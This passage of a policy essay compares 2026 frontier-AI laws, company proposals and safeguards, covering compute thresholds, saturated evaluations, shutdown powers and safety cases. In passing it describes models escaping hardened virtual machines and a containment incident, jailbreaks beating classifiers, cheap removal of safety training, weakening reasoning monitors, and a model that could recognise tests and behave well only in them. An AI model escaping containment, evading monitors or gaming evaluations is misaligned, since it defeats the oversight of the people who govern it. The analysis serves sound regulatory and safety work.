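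They also cite the early internet to argue that initial design choices can last for decades. That is a reason to act early, but equally a reason not to write a control into law before anyone knows whether it works.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, but if they wait, the public may go unprotected. A law that produces evidence is supposed to ease the dilemma by helping officials write better rules later. The study says that early choices will shape how California manages risk for years, including how much detail frameworks contain, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports.

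This approach implies a rough minimum level of detail, because an official can verify a framework only if it is specific enough to compare with what the company did. The official can check a great deal if the framework names the tests, the result that triggers action and the person who decides, but almost nothing if it only includes a statement like "We test for biological risk." Security details are an exception, and it makes more sense for companies to share them with the state in confidence.

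California has so far relied more on trust than on verification. Because SB 53 requires no auditor, the state depends heavily on incident reports, whistleblowers and the developers' own summaries. In September 2026, a coalition that included ARI (2026) told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had any "meaningful insight" into whether companies kept their commitments. Singer and colleagues partly concede the point. They want California to build its capacity for assessment and say SB 53 should not be the last word, but they argue that a modest law now will inform a stronger one. This is reasonable if the stronger law arrives before the danger does, but neither study can show that it will.

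The Carnegie study and the California report share contributors, so the study is not an independent assessment of the report. Singer was a lead writer of both. Cuéllar co-led the California report, contributed to the Carnegie study and has since joined Anthropic.

### Three bills in Congress

Washington had left legislation to the states, but by mid-2026 it was intervening in model releases itself. According to ARI, in June the Trump administration, without using a statute, in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back for a time. ARI's later blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". An unwritten standard is worse for a developer than a vague statute, because it gives the developer no text to cite in a dispute.

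Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with bipartisan support. He promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Many of the rules in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are clear. Large developers would publish a framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they followed it. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them at least once a year. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

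The bill's central principle is much less clear. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so if the test simply compares expected values, the model would pass with $2 billion in anticipated benefits. Few people would consider that safe, particularly if the benefits went mostly to the developer and its customers while the damage fell on everybody else.

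One specific rule in the July bill, the compute threshold, could also become less useful over time because the Commerce official could raise it but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, the law would not cover those models unless Congress amended it.

After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By December, the act, led by the Democrat Lori Trahan, had been revised and had two rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Under all of them, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

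The revised FRONTIER Act has been called the least prescriptive because it has no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, verifiers may apply different tests, and developers would have reason to prefer the most lenient verifier, as builders in New Zealand did with private certifiers. The July text partly addresses this by requiring the Commerce Department to approve each verifier's methods in advance. The department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if technology made its methods obsolete or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded. This could keep tests current without new legislation, but officials would need to recognise when a method had become obsolete.

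Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the simplest specific rule of the three. It would bar anyone from releasing an advanced model without government approval, in effect formalising what the administration already does. Licensing gives officials a definite moment to intervene, but the Hugging Face incident involved a model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a release licence would have come too late to help.

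The SAFE AI Act, a draft with backers from both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as release. Models would have to meet government standards. The act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build models. Limits on resources would be much easier to enforce because an inspector can count chips. The pace of progress is so hard to measure that Anthropic has already redefined its threshold for automated research twice.

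Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and developers could release several generations of models in that time. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately, but these would help during the delay only if an official noticed the danger in time.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators took another approach in September, drafting a bill that combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The duty of care resembles the general half of SB 1047. Two days after that report, ARI's coalition asked the Senate for binding standards set by government and for states to keep the right to go further.

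### Hazard levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, makes the most direct case for fixed safeguards. It recommends that federal agencies, including the national laboratories, the intelligence services and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, define a scale of AI hazards and set required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched each model's level.

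The paper sets out the principle that riskier models need stronger protection. The safeguards would be specific rules, but the paper lists none and leaves the agencies the harder work of writing them.

It is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure, and a pathogen's properties usually change slowly. AI has no comparable quantity to measure and no similarly stable properties. Anthropic's first policy used the same biosafety analogy and ran into this difficulty.

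Unlike Anthropic, government officials have classified knowledge of weapons and don't lose revenue by declaring a model dangerous. They could therefore remove much of the pressure that Karnofsky described inside Anthropic to conclude that a model was below the line. But they wouldn't be able to make some of the necessary measurements either, because nobody knows how. The proposal seems more promising for the lower levels, where developers already use safeguards, than for the higher ones. Six months also looks optimistic, given that Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline several times as long.

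### What ARI and the companies want

ARI published its blueprint in August 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's leaders published proposals within hours of each other. Deutscher (2026) summarises them in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*. Microsoft published *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) in December.

| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave general |
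|---|---|---|
| ARI | Five risk areas that every framework must cover; quarterly filings on automated AI research, and notice of major changes within four business days | "Adequate" safeguards, which the regulator would define and update |
| Anthropic | A risk assessment whenever a developer starts building a model or deploys one internally; simulated attacks to test the security of weights | Safety that improves in step with capability |
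| OpenAI | Safety demonstrations at successive capability thresholds, with no values yet | "Sufficient" safeguards at each threshold |
| Microsoft | Government testing before release of the most advanced models; an identity, an owner and limited permissions for every AI agent; an external "safety brake" on high-consequence systems | "Meaningful" human control; limits that tighten as autonomy grows |

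ARI would turn its principle into rules through a regulator that revises the minimum standard on a fixed cycle and never lowers it. A ban on lowering standards could preserve mistakes. If NIST had been unable to relax its standards after 2004, websites might still have to require a symbol in every password. ARI anticipates this by letting the regulator relax technical requirements when safety science improves, as long as the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink. This is sensible, but it requires measuring that margin, and there is no good way to do so for rare catastrophes.

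ARI is also unusually clear about what should happen if the regulator and a developer disagree over whether a safeguard is adequate. It would halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. OpenAI's framework left that decision to OpenAI. Under ARI's rule, a regulator could stop a harmless model merely by disputing its safeguards, so the rule's effects depend greatly on how quickly disputes are resolved.

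Amodei wants the government to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This sounds like the promise Anthropic dropped in February after failing to find clear thresholds. Anthropic could fairly answer that a law would also bind its rivals, which removes its main reason for refusing to pause alone. Amodei would also have a federal agency or a licensed auditor make the judgment, and have independent auditors work inside developers with "employee-like access". Those changes address the incentive problem, but the thresholds still need to be defined.

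OpenAI's position changed considerably in six months. In June, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed building a federal law from what the states had already agreed, with CAISI as the main federal institution. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in a critique, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that policymakers had yet to build most of what the scheme would need, and that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would have let government stop or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests, somewhat as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. OpenAI has since argued for mandatory national rules based on capability. In its second blueprint, it defended starting with safeguards that everyone already accepts and strengthening them with experience. That is a practical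 way to pass a law, but safeguards that companies already accept will rarely require them to change.

Microsoft's most specific rules come from ordinary computer security, where giving each user an identity and limited permissions is long-established practice. These rules should stay useful longer than a rule about how to train a model, because they don't depend on how the model works. An external brake can still function if the model misbehaves. Microsoft sells cloud computing and identity software, and would profit from a law that required both. Regulators should still require agents to be identifiable, but write the requirement so that any supplier can meet it.

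Microsoft also wants legislators to authorise a series of escalating measures in advance. Officials would begin by demanding more information or testing, and could go as far as cutting off computing power or placing a system under stronger public control. Developers would know which measures they might face, but Microsoft's summary includes no fixed test for moving from one to the next.

### The power to switch a model off

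Later proposals have revived SB 1047's shutdown capability in a different form. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that in July, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm". California proposals in late 2026 also called for emergency shutdowns, along with independent monitors.

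These powers specify the action but define only in general terms when it can be taken, which is probably right, since nobody can list every emergency in advance. But a company ordered to stop a model at once may still need hours to do it, as OpenAI did in September. A law that creates the power to order a shutdown should therefore also include SB 1047's requirement that companies build the ability to carry one out, preferably with a time limit.

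A general trigger could let an official shut down a service that hospitals and businesses rely on, either by mistake or to punish a company for political reasons. ARI would address this by limiting the shutdown order rather than defining the emergency more exactly. Only senior officials in named offices could issue an order, and it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

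The best argument for having monitors in place beforehand is that seventy-two hours is very little time to assemble that evidence from scratch. Monitors who spend years inside one company may adopt its views, so ARI would rotate its examiners and limit their ability to take jobs at developers they had examined.

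## How do specific safeguards and general principles age?

Legislators may take years to amend a law, so the wording of these American proposals would have to work for models that don't exist yet. A specific rule can become ineffective even when everyone obeys it. Its numerical threshold may stop tracking the danger, the test it relies on may no longer work for newer models, attackers may defeat the safeguard it names, or the danger may shift to a stage of development it doesn't cover. General principles don't go out of date in these ways, but people can come to interpret them differently.

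### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers often set thresholds in training computation as a proxy for what a model can do, because a developer can estimate the computation before training and an outsider can check it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a formula for most language models, which is six times the number of weights in use times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26.

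*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Computation becomes a worse proxy for capability every year because developers find better training methods and data. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations takes 10^25 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23, three years later. Three years have now passed since the EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

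The assumed tripling is probably too slow. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, including gains from post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful product. At that rate, what took 10^25 operations in 2023 takes 10^22 now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects slower estimates, close to the assumed tripling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be as high as 60-fold, but it covers only the computation needed to reproduce abilities that another model has already shown.

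| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Operations needed after three years for what once took 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7× | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 3× | Assumed, for illustration | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 3.2× | Falling cost of running models at a fixed score, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 60× | MIRI's high estimate | 4.6 × 10^19 |

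Ho is 80 percent confident that the true rate is between 2× and 50× a year. After three years, matching the 2023 capability would therefore take between 8 × 10^19 and 1.3 × 10^24 operations, a range far too wide for setting a legal threshold. But even at the slowest rate, a developer would need only an eighth of the original computation.

The lower rows of the table may be unreliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large models much more than small ones: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Ho reports that in the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Gains measured on huge models would therefore shrink when developers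 tried to repeat them on small ones. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated from there to models 100,000 times larger.

Meanwhile, the same thresholds cover a growing number of models that are no longer at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computation for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 operations. The first model it knew of above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and it projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

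The same threshold can therefore be too low for one purpose and too high for another. Officials who want to examine only the ten or twenty most advanced models must keep raising it, while those who want to cover every model with some dangerous ability must keep lowering it, which would bring in many old and harmless models. Erben and colleagues prefer to focus on the most advanced models. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, and suggested that regulators could also tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run it lists, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25.

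A compute threshold seems better used to help officials decide which developers to look at first, since falling below it doesn't show that a model is safe. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold, though the Act has no automatic formula for doing so, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

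### Computation after training, and distillation

A developer or user can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 2 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent, and the attacker can find the working attack by running them all.

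None of this adds to the training total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the EU's threshold nor the American reporting rule of 2023, since revoked, imposed any duty based on this later computation. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons extensively. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they show how a model could stay a factor of ten below even the European threshold. Regulators can't just add the later computation to the total, because when training ends, nobody knows how much of it users will run.

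Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, weakens the link further. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance for about 3 percent of the training computation. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 operations, the small model would need 3 × 10^24 and fall below both thresholds, provided the regulator counted only the small model's own training. The ratio may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger and do much more. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, took less than 10^25 operations to train.

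Regulators already know about a company that distils its own large model. They are more likely to miss a second company that trains a small model on the answers of the first company's model. Erben and colleagues want regulators to count computation broadly, but warn that any definition gives developers a reason to design around it.

Two versions of California's SB 1047 show how differently thresholds can age. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. As efficiency improved, the law would have covered smaller models without an amendment. In the final version, legislators replaced the performance clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Computing tends to get cheaper, and once prices had fallen by a little over a third,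 a model that used to cost $150 million to train would cost less than $100 million. The law would no longer cover it, even though it was just as dangerous. The May version aged better in principle, but it relied on common benchmarks to judge which models were equivalent, and benchmarks soon go out of date.

### Tests that models now pass

A test of dangerous abilities is most useful while models fail it. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing a virus, it probably can't guide an amateur through the work. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Evaluators therefore learn little from the test once every new model passes it.

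This has happened in biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialisms, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. A rule that defined danger as an expert-level score would have applied to o3 and probably to most leading models since. But the score did not show whether an amateur using o3 would succeed in making anything. Anthropic had the same problem with its own quick biology tests, which was one reason its thresholds proved so ambiguous. In cybersecurity, Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, so that test could not show whether its successor was any better.

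The effect of saturation on a rule depends on what passing the test triggers. If a pass requires a developer to switch on a filter it has already built, saturation means the filter is always on, which is safe but adds some expense and inconvenience. The problem arises at the next level up, where the developer needs a harder test to decide whether existing safeguards are still enough. If it has no such test, it must rely on judgment, and the specific trigger has become a general principle even though nobody rewrote the rule.

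Researchers can build harder tests, but these may not stay useful for long either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to combine many benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can track general progress and compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. But a higher score only shows that a model is more capable than models ranked below it, and a regulator would still have to decide what level of capability is dangerous.

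### Defences that attackers learn to beat

In the first published results for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025, the filters reduced the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Four people still got through all eight levels of a public contest that February. By October 2026, Anthropic's automated attacker was better than the human bounty hunters.

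The early filters hadn't changed. A filter's robustness depends on the attacks it faces, so a figure like 4.4 percent holds only for the attacks in that test. Anthropic's policy sets its minimum at a filter as robust as the first classifiers, and that minimum protects less as attacks improve. OpenAI's jailbreak results for Astra will become outdated for the same reason.

A rule that a filter must withstand a set amount of effort, such as 1,000 hours of expert attack, would also become outdated, because an expert with an automated attacker can do far more in an hour than one working by hand. A rule requiring developers to repeat the test with the strongest methods available at the time would last longer, but it would bring back some of the uncertainty of a general principle, because somebody would have to decide which methods are strongest.

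Some defences fail all at once. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, which was possible because Meta had published the weights. A rule requiring developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests therefore protects much less when anyone can download the model, however well the developer complied.

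Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers is also becoming a less reliable safeguard, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what they write.

### Duties that start at release

Legislators often attach duties to a model's release because that is when the public can first use it. This made sense when models mainly answered questions and could do little harm until they were released or stolen. Developers now let unreleased models run code on company networks and help build the next generation of models. More of the danger therefore comes before release, when these duties don't yet apply.

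The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case, because OpenAI didn't plan to release the main model involved. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may still apply to models that stay inside a company, but developers would have more legal certainty if the text said so plainly.

Compute thresholds do better here, though they are a flawed measure of danger. Providers must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, and Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. They recommend a first notice when the company commits its computing power, another when training ends, and a third when the model is final. The early notice would contain little about the model's abilities, which don't exist yet, but it would give officials time to prepare.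 Even this trigger may become less clear as companies update their models continuously, which makes it harder to say when a training run starts.

Drafters could avoid some of the problem by naming the dangerous activity instead of the stage. OpenAI did this in August when it required monitoring for training and tests in which capable models used tools. That rule applies whether the model is an experiment or a future product. It covers models at least as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly everything OpenAI trains will eventually meet that condition, but in this case the result is more monitoring.

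### Principles that change without amendment

Changes to a specific rule usually leave a record. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed to raise the EU's compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Anyone who disagreed could object, because the threshold is a number in a published law. If a company's policy only requires risk to be "acceptable", the same commercial pressure can lead it to accept more risk without changing the text, so outsiders have no old and new versions to compare. This makes drift hard to document, and there is better evidence of how it could happen than of how often it does.

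A safety standard can loosen over time if it takes rivals' models into account, as both OpenAI and Google DeepMind can do when they judge a release. Suppose every company accepts a release that adds 10 percent to the existing risk. After eight releases that each add this much, the total risk is 1.1^8, or about 2.1 times what it was, even though each company has honestly applied the same test. A company could prevent this by measuring the added risk from a fixed date instead of from the latest competing model.

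Experience can also mislead. A developer that releases ten models without a disaster may conclude that its safeguards are sufficient, especially when a launch date is approaching and that conclusion is convenient. But if each release had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a risk most people would consider intolerable, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of getting through all ten without one. The RAF made a similar mistake with its Nimrod aircraft.

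The EU Code's "state of the art" requirement resists some of this pressure, but it requires only that a safeguard be among the best available. If the best available method becomes less effective, as may be happening with monitoring of models' reasoning, a developer can still meet the requirement with weaker protection than before.

The AI Act's threshold for "high-impact capabilities" also rises as models improve. The term means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model equal to the best of 2023 no longer fits the definition, even though it can do everything it could then. According to Erben and colleagues, one reason this might be acceptable is that society adapts. For example, people can patch the software flaws that a model finds. It is less clear that they have adapted to whatever help a model can give with biological weapons.

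The same looseness lets officials demand more without waiting for new legislation. Negotiators settled the AI Act's general duties before the escapes of 2026. The AI Office still used the Act to question OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes, with help from outside experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). If lawmakers had listed only the incidents they could imagine in 2023, the companies might have had a better argument for refusing to answer. The general duty will have been useful only if the Commission can also act on the answers.

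OpenAI also made its practice stricter without changing the text. It interpreted "sufficiently minimize" as requiring much more monitoring in September than in June. But it took a serious incident to prompt that change, while the pressure to release models is constant. A company is therefore more likely to apply a general principle more strictly after a disaster and more loosely between disasters, unless someone outside the company has the power to keep the standard steady.

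### Controls that have lasted

Encryption is the best example of a specific safeguard that ages slowly. If attackers' computing power tripled every year for 50 years, it would grow by a factor of 3^50, or about 2^79, and guessing a 256-bit key would still be as hard as guessing a 177-bit key is today. If AI training efficiency improved at the same rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations to reach today would take 96 percent less computation in three years. The drafters of the encryption rule could leave an enormous margin with almost no drawback. A compute threshold has no such margin, because raising it misses dangerous models and lowering it catches harmless ones.

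Other controls last because they concern things the developer can count or switch off.

| Control | Why it lasts | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored weights | The margin far exceeds attackers' progress | Someone finds a flaw in the cipher, or steals the key |
| A register of copies and regular reviews of access | It doesn't depend on how the model works | An authorised employee steals the weights |
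| Hosting the model instead of publishing it | The developer can monitor, patch or withdraw it | Thieves copy the weights, or the developer doesn't look |
| Training with no route to the internet | It removes a path instead of predicting behaviour | Someone leaves a connection open |
| Deadlines for reporting incidents | New kinds of attack don't change the calendar | Nobody notices the incident |

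Most of the evidence on how safeguards age comes from ordinary computer security, because rules written for frontier models are too recent to have much of a record. The best evidence from AI itself concerns hosting. Toh and Jain list what a developer can do while it controls access to a model, including limiting use, investigating abuse, updating safeguards and shutting the model down. The developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded.

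Ansari reaches a similar conclusion after rating twenty ways to govern models in use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive it. But Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment, though a second person checked seven of them.

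How long an isolation rule stays useful depends partly on its wording. OpenAI's attacking models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, so a rule that specified such machines would have needed revision within months. A rule that a model in training must have no route to the internet would still make sense, although the developer would have to keep closing routes as it found them.

A specific rule can also last if somebody keeps part of it up to date. For example, NIST requires new passwords to be checked against a list of common and stolen ones, which grows with every leak without any change to the rule. A rule on misuse filters could similarly require developers to test against a shared collection of attacks, which an outside body would update as people discovered new ones. Because developers would train against the collection, the body would have to keep some of the attacks secret.

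The longest-lasting controls mostly protect a model's weights and limit who can use it. They do much less to stop a customer with a valid account from getting help with a weapon. Stopping that customer still depends on filters, refusals and monitoring, so the rules that most often need rewriting are ones that guard against one of the most serious dangers.

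## How can anyone check that a general standard has been met?

Defences against misuse go out of date quickly, so rules about them tend to state aims, such as safeguards that are "sufficiently robust". An inspector can't confirm that a filter is sufficient without evidence of how well it works and a view of how much risk is tolerable. If the developer supplies both, as OpenAI did with Astra, the developer in effect decides what the standard requires. A general principle therefore needs an assessor, preferably one who gains nothing from the release.

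### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case gives the assessor something definite to examine. It starts with a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones, each narrow enough to support with evidence such as test results or security records. An argument then explains why the evidence supports the claim. Writers sometimes omit this argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published outline for offering evidence, but no argument, to support its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

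Suppose a developer wants to show that its model doesn't materially help a novice build a biological weapon. It must first define "materially", which includes choosing what to compare the model with. If it chose rivals' current models, the standard would loosen as those models improved, so a fixed baseline is safer. For its threshold on more advanced weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

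The developer could then divide the claim like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model gives novices little help, even without safeguards | A trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks, with or without the model | A model that doesn't help with the stand-ins won't help with a weapon |
| 2. The safeguards block whatever help it could give | Hired attackers failed to get past the filters and refusals | Real attackers will do no better than the hired ones |
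| 3. Novices can't reach the model without its safeguards | A security audit, and a list of every product with its filters switched on | The audit and the list cover every route to the model |
| 4. The developer would catch and fix a new jailbreak in time | Monitoring records and past response times | New jailbreaks will be about as easy to spot as old ones |

The case succeeds if claim 1 holds, or if claims 2, 3 and 4 all hold.

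Claim 1 is hard to establish even with a good trial. If 100 novices use the model and none completes the tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because 0.97^100 is about 5 percent. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the developer would need to test about 3,000 novices and see no successes. Quick biology tests no longer help, since leading models pass most of them.

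Most developers of leading models would therefore have to rely on the safeguards. If an assessor is 90 percent confident in each of claims 2, 3 and 4, and the claims are independent, the assessor should be only about 73 percent confident that all three hold (0.9^3).

The weakest step is the argument for claim 2, which infers "attackers will fail" from "our testers failed". Testers may have a few weeks, while attackers have as long as the model stays available and can use methods that nobody had invented when the tests took place, such as Anthropic's automated attacker. More testing before release reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, so much depends on claim 4.

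Claim 3 can fail too, even though it sounds like routine administration. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic left a large group of users outside the protection it had built. Contractors are presumably less likely than the general public to want a bioweapon. But a safety case that assumed the filters covered everyone would have been wrong, however good the filters were.

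Anthropic's August Risk Report claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. The experiments and the examination of training each establish only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four kinds of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion only if they would fail for different reasons. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine several of them at once.

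### Safety cases written too late

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without enough of the method. Their main objection is that researchers mostly design AI safety cases for a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing alarming. Aerospace engineers also run tests, but they consider an engine safe mainly because of decisions they made while designing it.

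For biological weapons, Feakins and colleagues would start with the training data. Developers can't remove everything relevant from such a large dataset, so they also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that works imperfectly, they add another safeguard. At each stage they record what they did, how much risk remains and who accepted it. They keep making this case after release, until they withdraw the model.

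Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards. They want the overall argument to stay flexible, since a case should change with the system and its setting, but they would welcome industry standards for particular hazards, like those that carmakers follow. Their position therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the advice of Schuett and colleagues that requirements should become more specific as good practices emerge.

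Feakins and colleagues are right about timing, since a safety case written for a product release would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing. Their comparison with engines is less convincing. Engineers understand why a design decision makes an engine safer, but nobody can trace most of a model's behaviour to particular training decisions, so a safety case for a model will have to rely more on tests. The method is also untried on an actual frontier model, as the paper illustrates it with an outline that draws on existing research.

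Greenblatt, a critic cited by Feakins and colleagues, thinks that arguing for safety biases the judgment of people who write safety cases, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Other researchers have suggested reading a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases. A good outside reviewer could provide much of the same scrutiny by looking for reasons to disbelieve the developer.

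### Who can review, and who can stop a release

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions and Anthropic has concluded that a model in it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but The Next Web reported that the Trust had not done so.

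Reviewers receive the report with only legally required redactions and have 30 days to comment. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally decide how to respond. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a separate outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. This check is closer to an ordinary audit and doesn't cover whether the results were safe.

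| Method | Access | Independence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external review | Nearly the whole Risk Report, and answers to some questions | Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust approves them | None |
| Third-party audit of procedures | Whatever records show that the company kept to its policy | The company commissions the auditor | None, unless a law adds it |
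| Tests by the British and American institutes | Mostly what developers agree to provide | No commercial stake, but they need developers' cooperation | None of their own |
| US government intervention in 2026 | Models before their general release | No commercial stake, but political and security aims | Yes, in practice |
| EU AI Office | It can demand documents and access to models | A public body with powers set by law | The Commission can order a model off the market |

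American officials suspended Claude Fable 5 through an export-control directive within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they also had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while they assessed it. But when officials can block a model without publishing any criteria, the public can't tell from their decision whether the developer met a general standard.

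Outside reviewers have the opposite problem, since they can explain their reasoning in detail but can't block anything. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several faults in the survey. On the most important question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", which could mean anything from no chance to nearly even odds.

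Five people initially gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with these five, but not with the people whose answers implied less risk. It reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

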